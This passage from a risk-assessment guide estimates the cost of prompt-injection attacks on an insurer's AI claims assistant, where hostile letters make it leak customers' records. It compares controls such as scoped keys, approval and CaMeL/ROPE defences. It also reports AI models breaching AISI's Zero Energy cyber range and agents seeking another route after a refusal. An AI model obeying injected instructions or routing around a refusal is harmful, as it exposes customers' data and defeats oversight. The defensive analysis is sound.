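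A rate of 0.12 leaks a year means about one leak every eight years. If leaks occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 11 per cent (1 − e^−0.12). The €48,000 loss is an annual average. In most years the insurer will lose nothing, and in a year with a leak it will lose €400,000 or more. A small company might survive losing €48,000 every year but not €400,000 in a single year, so the risk register should show both figures.

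The €400,000 might consist of €90,000 to investigate and repair the system, €60,000 to notify and support customers, €150,000 in fines and compensation, and €100,000 in lost business. Some harm has no natural price. Camacho and colleagues list harm to people's rights and mental health separately from financial losses, and the insurer could likewise record how many customers' medical reports would leak.

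Suppose the insurer requires a person to approve any lookup outside the current claim, which cuts the 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The expected loss falls to €9,600 a year, so the approvals are worth up to €38,400 a year for this attack alone.

The 5 per cent success rate is the least stable figure in the calculation. If the vendor updates the model without notice, the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 25 per cent, and the insurer would not know the new rate until it tested again.

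| Injection success | Expected annual loss without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €9,600 | €1,920 |
| 5% | €48,000 | €9,600 |
| 25% | €240,000 | €48,000 |

Even if the update has made the model five times as easy to fool, approval keeps the expected loss at the original €48,000. A control outside the model therefore also makes the expected loss depend less on what the insurer doesn't know about the model.

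A new test would narrow the range. If 10 of 200 independent hostile letters succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 2.4 to 9.0 per cent, which gives €23,000 to €86,000 a year without approval. This estimate applies only to letters like those in the test.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead. They rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. Camacho and colleagues observe that most approaches to AI risk go no further than a matrix of this kind, despite its well-known faults, and cite a 2008 critique by Cox.

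A small example shows some of the faults. Suppose a likelihood of 2 means 0.01 to 0.1 events a year, a likelihood of 3 means 0.1 to 1, and an impact of 4 means €100,000 to €1 million.

| Event | Events a year | Cost of one | Matrix score | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage after a storm | 0.9 | €900,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 | €810,000 |
| Hostile letter | 0.12 | €400,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 | €48,000 |
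| Small leak at a supplier | 0.11 | €110,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 | €12,100 |
| Stolen database key | 0.09 | €900,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | €81,000 |

The outage and the supplier's leak have the same score, although the expected loss from the outage is 67 times as high. The stolen key scores lower than the supplier's leak but would cost nearly seven times as much in an average year.

Matrix scores are also a poor guide to choosing controls. Cutting outages from 0.9 to 0.12 a year would save €702,000 and leave their score at 12. Approving lookups would save only €38,400 but lower the hostile letter's score to 8. A manager could also lower the letter's score to 8 just by splitting its entry into two, one for new letters and one for stored letters, each with 0.06 leaks a year.

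Risk matrices are quick to use, anyone can read them, and they don't suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A matrix with numerical bands is good enough to sort 50 risks into those that need a calculation and those that don't, but it is a bad way to decide how much to spend.

### CVSS and its extensions for AI

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, whether the attacker needs an account or a user's help, and how much an attack could harm confidentiality, integrity and availability.

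The hostile-letter vulnerability would get a high CVSS score, because anyone can email the insurer and no employee has to click anything. But the score would be the same whether the insurer received 12 hostile letters a year or 1,200, because CVSS measures severity. An assessor who enters the score as a likelihood is therefore misreading it. CVSS also has only two values for attack complexity, low and high, so an injection that works 1 per cent of the time could score the same as one that works 25 per cent.

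OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from CVSS and adds characteristics of agents, such as autonomy, memory and tool use. These help to distinguish a model that only drafts letters from one that sends them. The score still measures only severity and does not estimate how often an attack will happen or what it will cost this insurer.

### FAIR and simulation

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating risk in monetary terms. Assessors split risk into the frequency of loss events and the size of each loss, then keep splitting those until they can estimate each part. The hostile-letter calculation is a simple version of this method.

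FAIR users normally enter ranges instead of single figures. A program then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a random value from each range, multiplying the values and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure of each of these ranges and keeps the 50 and 40 per cent fixed.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile letters a year | 4 | 12 | 36 |
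| Injection success | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Cost of one leak | €100,000 | €400,000 | €1.6 million |

Multiplying all the low values gives €800 a year, and all the high ones €2.88 million. That range is too wide to be useful, because reaching either end would require all three quantities to be extreme at once. If each quantity follows a lognormal distribution, meaning it is as likely to be more than three times its middle value as less than a third of it, 90 per cent of the simulated results lie between about €4,400 and €525,000.

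The mean result is nearly €140,000, almost three times the €48,000 from multiplying the medians. The median result is still €48,000, but the very high results raise the mean far more than the very low ones reduce it. An insurer that bases its reserves on median estimates will therefore set aside too little.

A simulation can make guesses look like measurements. The €525,000 depends on the ranges and the choice of distribution, so the assessor should report both with the result. Simple simulations also draw each value independently. If fraudsters send more letters once they learn that the model is easy to fool, high values will occur together more often than in the simulation, which will therefore underestimate the worst results.

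### Controls that share a cause

Multiplying the failure rates of two controls underestimates the risk when both tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose an insurer puts two filters in front of its model, and each misses 10 per cent of hostile letters. If the filters fail independently, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of the letters. But if the second filter misses 80 per cent of what the first one misses, both miss 10% × 80% = 8%. With 12 hostile letters a year, the insurer would then expect about one a year to reach the model, compared with about one every eight years if the filters failed independently.

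Two filters can fail for the same reason if they use the same language model, were trained on the same examples, or read text from which an email gateway has removed the warning signs. A human reviewer can also fail for the same reason as the filters, for example when a claims handler relies on a summary that a hostile letter has influenced.

A Bayesian network can include shared causes in the calculation. It is a diagram of uncertain events, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each event. Here the shared cause might be a style of attack that is new to both filters. In the network, the filters are independent once the style of attack is known.

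| Style of hostile letter | Share of letters | Missed by each filter | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| Familiar | 90% | About 1% | About 0.01% |
| All letters | 100% | About 10% | About 8% |

If a letter has got past one filter, there is about a 90 per cent chance that its style is unfamiliar. A third filter of the same kind would therefore lower the share that gets through only from about 8.1 to 7.3 per cent. A key that opens only the claimant's file would reduce the risk much more.

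A Bayesian network requires many probabilities. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs a table with 32 rows (2⁵), and few organisations have evidence for most of them. An insurer with two filters can more easily run both on the same 500 hostile letters and count how many both miss. If each filter misses 50 letters and the filters fail independently, both would miss about five. If both miss 40, the insurer should use 8 per cent as the probability that a hostile letter passes both filters, and treat the pair as one control.

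### A simulation of the whole system

Camacho and colleagues extend simulation from one attack path to the whole system. They arrange the blocks that represent its components in levels, according to how deep an attacker has to go to reach them. Each simulated attack follows these steps:

1. The program chooses where the attack enters, using a probability for each entry point or combination of entry points.
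2. It decides at random whether the defences there fail. The probability that they do is called the probability of not protecting the block.
3. If they fail, the attack tries to spread along each outgoing connection, which has its own probability of failure.
4. The program generates the damage to each affected block and combines it. Repair costs add up, but if two components are down for six and ten hours at the same time, the system is down for ten hours, not 16.

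A simulation program randomly draws the number of attacks in a year, adds up their costs, and repeats this thousands of times. The assessor gets a curve of possible annual losses and a count of how often attackers compromise each component.

To demonstrate the method, the researchers simplified a real case of a company that rents out automated cars. They simulated 10,000 years with the existing protections and found a 95 per cent value at risk, the loss exceeded in only 5 per cent of those years, of €1.32 million. They compared the 12 combinations of controls and insurance within a budget of €3,400. The best one cost €2,300 and lowered the value at risk to €59,520. It combined basic insurance, protection against attacks on the machine-learning models, and a package of patching and intrusion detection. It remained the best when the researchers varied the company's assumed aversion to risk.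 The figures depend on the case's assumed inputs and aren't a forecast for other companies.

The framework can take the probability of failure directly from test results. In one example, a defence raised an image classifier's accuracy under attack from about 87 to 93 per cent, which reduced the probability of failure from about 13 to 7 per cent. The insurer could use its injection tests in the same way, provided that the attacks adapted to the defences.

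Camacho and colleagues also model the attacker's choice of target. The simulated attacker compares the expected gain from attacking this company with the gain from attacking its competitors, so a visible control can reduce both the number of attacks and how often they succeed. This assumption is realistic for a gang that must concentrate its efforts, but less so if attackers can easily automate an attack and aim it at every insurer at once.

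To search large numbers of control combinations quickly, the researchers offer a shortcut:

probability of a loss = s₀ × e^−(α₁ + α₂ + …)

Here s₀ is the starting probability and each α is the strength of one control. Because adding exponents is the same as multiplying, each control removes the same share of the remaining probability whatever else the company has installed. For two filters that each let 10 per cent through, the formula gives a combined rate of 1 per cent, even if the true rate is 8 per cent. The shortcut therefore repeats the mistake of treating controls as independent. An insurer that used it would have to enter the two filters as a single control to avoid this.

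Camacho and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is technical and requires intensive modelling. The insurer could start with the eight connections in the claims assistant's attack graph, which need far fewer estimates than the full system.

### Estimates from experts and language models

Many of these inputs have to come from judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes a way to collect it, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Both papers are about criminals who use AI to attack other people's systems. The insurer can use the same method, but the papers' results don't measure the risk of an attack on the insurer's assistant.

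The researchers split each risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Experts then estimate each part using the four-step IDEA protocol. They investigate and give their own estimates, discuss them, and estimate again, and then an organiser aggregates the final answers. For each quantity, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence.

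The insurer could do this with an engineer, a fraud investigator, a claims handler and an outside tester. Suppose three of them put injection success at 2 per cent and the tester puts it at 20 per cent. These estimates give expected losses of €19,200 and €192,000 a year. The average of 6.5 per cent gives €62,400, which matches neither. Before averaging, the group should find out whether the tester knows something the others don't, for example that the vendor has just changed the model. Murray and colleagues keep such disagreement in the final result by simulating each expert's estimates separately and combining the distributions.

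They also discuss how finely to divide a risk into steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where a control would help most. But a list of steps leaves out some routes an attacker could take, and experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, so the combined figure may not describe any real attack. If the insurer already knows how often its whole test system leaks data, it should use that figure instead of estimating five steps separately.

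For one of the nine kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates and compared them with those of language models playing the role of experts. The models' probabilities were close to the experts'. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, the models' estimates of how much AI would increase the risk were often much lower. The models' estimates were also less uncertain than the experts', especially on questions about more capable AI.

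This is moderately good news for an insurer that can't afford a panel of experts, but a model can agree with human experts and still be wrong. The researchers point out that there is little data on real harm to check either group's estimates against. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, and a model's narrower ranges could reflect overconfidence rather than knowledge. The insurer could use a language model to suggest probabilities and look for weaknesses in its staff's reasoning, and take the number of letters and the cost of a leak from its own records wherever possible.

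People who know the subject can catch some bad estimates. To check their review process, the researchers sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had altered, and the expert objected to all three altered figures. The test was small, but the insurer could easily repeat it.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage, but they argue that numbers are still valuable because experts can see exactly where they disagree. That is a good reason for the insurer to write "5 per cent" instead of "unlikely", even when it isn't confident in the figure.

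### What attackers can now do

An estimate can also become wrong as attackers improve. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. This one represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

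Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models started on a machine with access to the network but no login for the company's domains. Their only guidance was the goal of taking control of the research systems by recovering the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
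| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the range. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They succeeded in all 12 runs, but the sample is small, and the true success rate on this range could be as low as 78 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

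Several features of the test made the attack easier than it might be in a real company:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automated protection was running on the machines, but no security team was watching or responding.
- Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
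- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The network was also small, with no cloud identity services or real users, so it did not resemble most companies' networks. But Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. The test shows that AI can find its own way through a well-defended network when nobody intervenes, but not whether it could stay hidden from a competent security team.

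The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on the same day. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says the progress of the most advanced models is changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports the agency's view that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. The NCSC thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic security standards, but it did not treat Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

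Criminals may soon have similar abilities without safeguards. The NCSC expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to gain these abilities during 2027. That forecast is based on such models trailing the best closed ones by four to six months, down from the six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025. However, AISI had cautioned that an earlier narrowing of the gap did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in ability.

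Zero Energy tested attacks on servers and accounts, not hidden instructions in letters, so it gives the insurer no reason to change the 5 per cent. Its results matter more for entries such as a stolen database key. If the assessor estimated that at 0.09 events a year because few criminals had the skill and patience to move through the network, that reason no longer holds. The insurer should look for every estimate that relies on an attack being difficult or expensive, and ask its security team how quickly it would notice an intruder.

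### Vulnerabilities found and vulnerabilities exploited

The number of known vulnerabilities is not a reliable substitute for the number of attacks, because it can change without a matching change in attacks. Citing NCSC guidance, dig.watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that more than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers in 2025. In the same year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed about 400 newly exploited vulnerabilities, including about 40 that attackers had used before a fix existed.

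That is about one exploited vulnerability for every 100 new ones. The ratio is approximate because some of the 400 may date from earlier years, and CISA can list only the exploitation it knows about. It is also an average over all software. A flaw in an email gateway that anyone can reach is much more likely to attract attackers than one in an obscure program on an isolated machine.

Discoveries of vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, and that large technology providers were fixing hundreds in a single update (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Martin had reported the same contrast in September (2026, *AI is set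 to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Two explanations are plausible. Defenders may be finding and fixing flaws before criminals can use them, which would make each new discovery less risky than before. Or attacks may lag behind, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and victims need time to notice. The NCSC leans towards the second explanation, since Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also says AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency.

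An insurer would be overreacting if it doubled all its likelihoods because its scanner found twice as many flaws, but it could underestimate the risk if it relied only on last year's attacks. It could keep its middle estimate of 12 hostile letters a year, because its own records are the best evidence of what arrives, and raise the top of the range from 36 to 120. At 120 letters a year, with the other figures unchanged, the expected annual loss would be €480,000 without approval of lookups and €96,000 with it.

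## Treating, accepting and reviewing the risks

The insurer expects leaks of customers' records caused by hostile letters to cost it €48,000 a year, so it could sensibly spend up to that much a year to prevent them. Because that figure can change with every model update, the insurer should first consider controls that still work when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

### Seven kinds of control

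The table starts with the controls that depend least on the model behaving well.

| Control | Example in the claims assistant | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the connection | The assistant has no policy lookup, and staff supply the claimant's file | Nobody restoring the connection |
| Narrow its permissions | Each key opens only the claimant's file | A tool server that checks keys correctly |
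| Separate untrusted content from authority | The bank account for a payment comes from the insurer's records, never from a letter | Correct labels for where each value came from |
| Require approval | A claims handler approves each payment | An attentive person who can see the original documents |
| Filter | The screening model checks emails | A filter that recognises the attack |
| Monitor | Several refused lookups on one claim set off an alert | Someone who responds in time |
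| Prepare to recover | Engineers keep clean copies of the retrieval index | Harm that the insurer can undo |

Monitoring and recovery come last because they help only after an attack has started. ETSI requires operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems, and recommends making sure they can restore a "known good state". For the claims assistant, that could be a copy of the index from before a hostile letter arrived, but no plan can undo the harm once a fraudster has read a medical report.

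OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a ChatGPT setting that removes connections. The setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and file downloads. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the company disables some features because it can't strongly guarantee that they keep data safe. With the setting on, hidden instructions in an uploaded file can still distort an answer, and OpenAI doesn't rule out leaks through connected apps.

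Even an agent with strict permissions can cause harm. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that operate computing infrastructure, lists the risks that remain after several layers of control. An agent can take a permitted action that is unwise, write a misleading summary, or send sensitive data to the model's vendor as part of its normal work. The layers also create many separate rules, and someone has to test that they stay consistent.

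### What architectural controls cost

*AutoDojo* measured how many ordinary tasks an agent completed under each defence and how often adaptive attacks succeeded. The table shows four of the ten defences on two models.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
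| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| Progent (restricts tool calls) | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| ROPE (checks where values come from) | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL (separates planning from reading) | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

CaMeL uses one model to write a program from the user's request alone, and a second model, which can't call tools, to read the untrusted text. It stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as before. With Progent, the agent completed only two fewer of the 57 tasks on either model. The filter was the worst choice of the four, because it removed harmless text that the agent needed and still let many attacks through.

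Newer models leave less risk for a control to remove. Only 1.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. CaMeL lowered that to 0.5 per cent, but also cut the share of tasks completed from 70.2 to 40.4 per cent. The attacker in this study had only six rounds to improve each attack, so an insurer cannot conclude from these results that a good model makes such controls unnecessary. In the Google DeepMind tests, which allowed 320 attempts, attacks succeeded against even the best model on a third of the tasks.

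How much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness also depends on the tasks. On a second set, where the agent discovers more of what it has to do as it works, Progent cut the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7 to 6.7 per cent. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, reported a completion rate of 36.7 per cent for their own defence on the same tasks, with 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeding. *AutoDojo*, by much the same team, reports that ROPE completed 43.3 per cent of tasks and let 2.9 per cent of attacks succeed. In both papers, the agent completed far more tasks with ROPE than it did with Progent.

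ROPE works in three steps. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model uses the user's request to determine which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as a bank account. Software then records where each piece of text came from. Whenever the agent tries to change something or send data out, ordinary code checks that each sensitive value appears in a source allowed to supply it. Rewording the hostile text doesn't help the attacker, because the check doesn't use a model to interpret the wording.

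With a rule like this, the insurer could pay only accounts already in its records. Legitimate claims from a new garage would fail the check, so a person would have to confirm the account by phone. ROPE also doesn't cover attacks that use the agent's reply to mislead people, such as a false summary for the claims handler.

The wording of the insurer's request to the assistant also affects the risk. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action to the document, compared with 17 per cent when the request specified everything. The first figure comes from only 24 cases, but the difference makes sense because "Deal with this email" gives a hostile email more influence over what the assistant does than "extract the invoice number, date and amount".

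### When human approval works

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated reviewer, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

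Human review would also have added little to the automated check. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those. The experiment supported a feature that Anthropic was about to make the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and developers with something to lose may be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

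Ordinary users did better in a smaller study, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. Another group, who first wrote standing rules for what the agent could do, blocked a share about 20 percentage points lower. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about.

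The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "read private messages", while the coding testers saw commands. Some of the excessive actions in Yan's study were also fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

Unclear approval prompts seem to contribute to AI agents damaging files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of such damage and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files.

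Approval is most useful when requests are rare, the reviewer can understand the consequences and a mistake would be hard to undo. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone and ask for extra confirmation if it can't.

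If six handlers approve 600 payments in an eight-hour day, each has under five minutes per payment. If only 60 payments need approval, because they are large or go to a new account, each handler has 48 minutes per payment. The other 540 need an automatic check of the account and amount, and a fraudster may try to keep payments below the amount that requires approval.

The same study warns that agents look for another route after a refusal, so when a handler refuses a payment, the tool server should block every new proposal on that claim until a person reopens it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. The insurer can test such measures by adding fake payments that should be refused to the queue, with the transfers blocked, and counting how many the handlers refuse.

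### Choosing a control for the hostile letter

The earlier estimate that approving lookups would cut the expected loss to €9,600 was based on the assumption that the reviewer would stop 80 per cent of the bad requests. The table compares that assumption with the coding testers' result and with two stronger controls.

| Option | Expected annual loss | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No new control | €48,000 | The risk stays as it is |
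| Approval that stops 80% | €9,600 | Staff time |
| Approval that stops 13.6% | About €41,500 | Staff time, for little protection |
| A key that opens only the claimant's file | At most €960 | The assistant can't compare claims to detect fraud |
| No policy lookup | None by this path | Staff must find 600 files a day |

At two minutes a file, the last option would take 20 hours of staff time a day. The key is the better choice because it removes nearly all of the risk, and a separate program can look for fraud. The €960 figure is based on the assumption that the tool server wrongly allows at most 1 per cent of an attacker's lookups, which the insurer can test directly.

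### Accepting the residual risk

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the risk owner or duty holder in safety-critical industries decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it, and developers document what they did about the risk. ETSI tells operators to choose controls in line with their costs and risk tolerance, but doesn't specify who must accept the residual risk.

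*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a useful example from Microsoft, although it concerns the dangerous capabilities of advanced AI models. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. They receive a written case that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that the model can be deployed securely.

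At the insurer, whoever signs off on a risk needs the authority to pay for more controls and to stop the assistant. A project manager whose bonus depends on launching on time shouldn't sign. The insurer could let the head of motor claims accept risks that would cost up to €100,000 in a single event, and send larger ones to the chief risk officer. Applying the limit to average annual cost would be a mistake, because the head of motor claims could then accept the hostile letter risk, which averages €48,000 a year even though one leak would cost €400,000.

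The record should include the range as well as the middle estimate, the source of each figure (tests, judgement or the vendor), and any assumption that would reverse the decision if it proved wrong. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) recommends checking for risks that arise when two or more capabilities interact, which a list of separately accepted risks can miss. Staff who use the assistant also need to know about the accepted risks, since a claims handler who has never heard of hidden instructions won't look for them.

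Sometimes nobody should accept the remaining risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C's advice that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. The insurer should refuse to deploy the system if a single event could ruin the company or cause serious harm that the company can't undo, and the only protection is the model working as intended. This would be the case if the customer database were too old to limit access by claim and nobody could check the outgoing letters.

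If the insurer refuses one design, it can still consider a safer one. ANSSI advises organisations to match an AI system's autonomy to the risk and to how critical its actions are, so the insurer could start with an assistant that only drafts summaries. It should also compare the assistant with its present process, because people also send letters to the wrong address.

### When to assess again

An acceptance applies only to the system that the assessors examined. The insurer should reassess after any of these changes.

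| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, or signs of a silent update | Adaptive attacks on the whole system, and every estimate that uses the injection success rate |
| New tool or wider permission | The contract table and attack graph for the connections involved |
| New data source | The check of who can write to it, and tests with hostile content in it |
| New supplier | The contract review, component tests and replacement exercise |
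| Incident at the insurer or a similar company | The search for the same attack path, and estimates of detection time |
| Attackers gain a new ability | Every estimate that relies on an attack being difficult or expensive |
| A control becomes weaker, such as a higher limit for payments without approval | Every entry that cites that control |

ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model version and repeat the security tests. It also recommends that they help operators prepare for model changes, for example by giving them preview access. The insurer should ask for preview access in its vendor contract so that it can finish the tests before a change reaches customers.

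Logs of an agent's past runs can show where a stricter check on its actions would have stopped it, but not what it would have done if refused and allowed to try again. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such checks and could not determine from 7,200 logged runs whether to adopt either one. Restarting only the affected runs from saved states led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent.

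### Periodic or continuous assessment?

If a system is assessed once a year and changes are spread evenly, a change goes unexamined for six months on average. Continuous assessment, which NIST recommends, shortens that delay, but Vassilev concedes that it "may be expensive".

For a small organisation, the expense is a serious objection. Suppose a tester costs €600 a day and a full assessment takes 20 days. One assessment a year costs €12,000, while a full-time tester working 220 days costs €132,000, nearly three times the expected loss from hostile letters. A compromise is to assess everything once a year and reassess only the affected parts after each change. With six changes a year at two days each, this takes 32 days and costs €19,200. Automated checks for silent updates can run between assessments at little extra cost.

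Free tools can help with some of the work. Poireault (2026), in *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*, describes RAID-AI, a website where security teams rate their own controls from zero to five without connecting any systems or uploading documents. But nobody verifies the answers, and the tool concentrates on ransomware, so a good score wouldn't show that the claims assistant can resist a hostile letter.

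A small organisation can save more by giving its assistant fewer permissions. If the assistant can't propose payments, the organisation doesn't have to retest payments for each new model version. Keys limited to one claim also still restrict the assistant when the vendor changes the model. These controls still need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools, "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. An organisation that can't afford even the compromise should not let an assistant send letters or propose payments.

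### A completed register entry

This entry covers the leak through a hostile letter, using invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Hidden instructions in a letter make the assistant send a fraudster other customers' records |
| Attack path | From the email gateway through the orchestrator, language model and tool server to the customer database, then out in a letter |
| Vulnerabilities | The model may follow instructions in a letter; the assistant's key opens every file |
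| Risk owner | Head of motor claims |
| Risk before new controls | 0.12 leaks a year at €400,000 each, or €48,000 a year |
| New controls | A key for each claim, owned by the tool server's lead engineer; letters only to the claimant's recorded address; an alert after three refused lookups |
| Cost | €15,000 to build and €3,000 a year; no comparison of claims by the assistant |
| Evidence | The tool server refused all 300 varied requests for other customers' files, so at 95% confidence it allows at most about 1% of such requests |
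| Residual risk | At most 0.0024 leaks a year, or €960 a year; one leak would still cost €400,000 |
| Uncertainty | With 120 hostile letters a year and 25% injection success, up to 0.12 leaks and €48,000 a year; real attacks may include kinds of request that nobody tested |
| Recorded elsewhere | False payments; misleading summaries; customer data held by the model's vendor |
| Decision | Accepted by the chief risk officer on 1 December 2026 |
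| Next review | 1 June 2027, or after any of the listed changes |

In the pessimistic case, the residual risk is as high as the original estimate. Spending the €15,000 is still worthwhile, because without the new key the same letters would cause six leaks a year and cost €2.4 million. The chief risk officer needs to see both figures, because accepting the entry means accepting the pessimistic case too.

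### A checklist for an outside reviewer

An outsider can use these questions, some of them adapted from ANSSI's self-assessment list, to judge an assessment without repeating it. Each comes with evidence that would be hard to produce if nobody had done the assessment.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the component list cover the whole system? | Entries for a supplier and a service account that the reviewer picks from invoices and access records |
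| Does the system need every connection? | An explanation of what would stop working without it |
| Does each account have only the permissions it needs? | Permissions exported from the live system, not from a design document |
| Did the assessors look for combinations of weaknesses? | A full path from a stranger's text to a payment or outgoing letter, with the controls at each step |
| Did the tests resemble a determined attack? | The model version, settings, number of attempts and any successful attacks, including adaptive ones |
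| Would the main control work if the model obeyed the attacker? | A test that sends the attacker's request straight to the tool |
| Does human approval work in practice? | Requests per hour, what reviewers see, and how many planted errors they catch |
| Where do the estimates come from? | A source and range for each figure, and a test of whether controls fail together |
| Did someone with enough authority accept the residual risk? | A signed entry with an expiry date, and an example of a risk that person refused to accept |
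| Is the assessment still current? | The same model version, tools and suppliers in the assessment and the live system |
| Can the organisation carry on without the AI system? | The date and results of the last exercise, and proof that it can retrieve its data in time |

A reviewer with little time should pick the risk register entry with the most damaging single event and trace it from the system diagram through the test results to the signature accepting the risk. If the entry cites a test that nobody can find, or a control that the live system doesn't have, the other entries need the same check.
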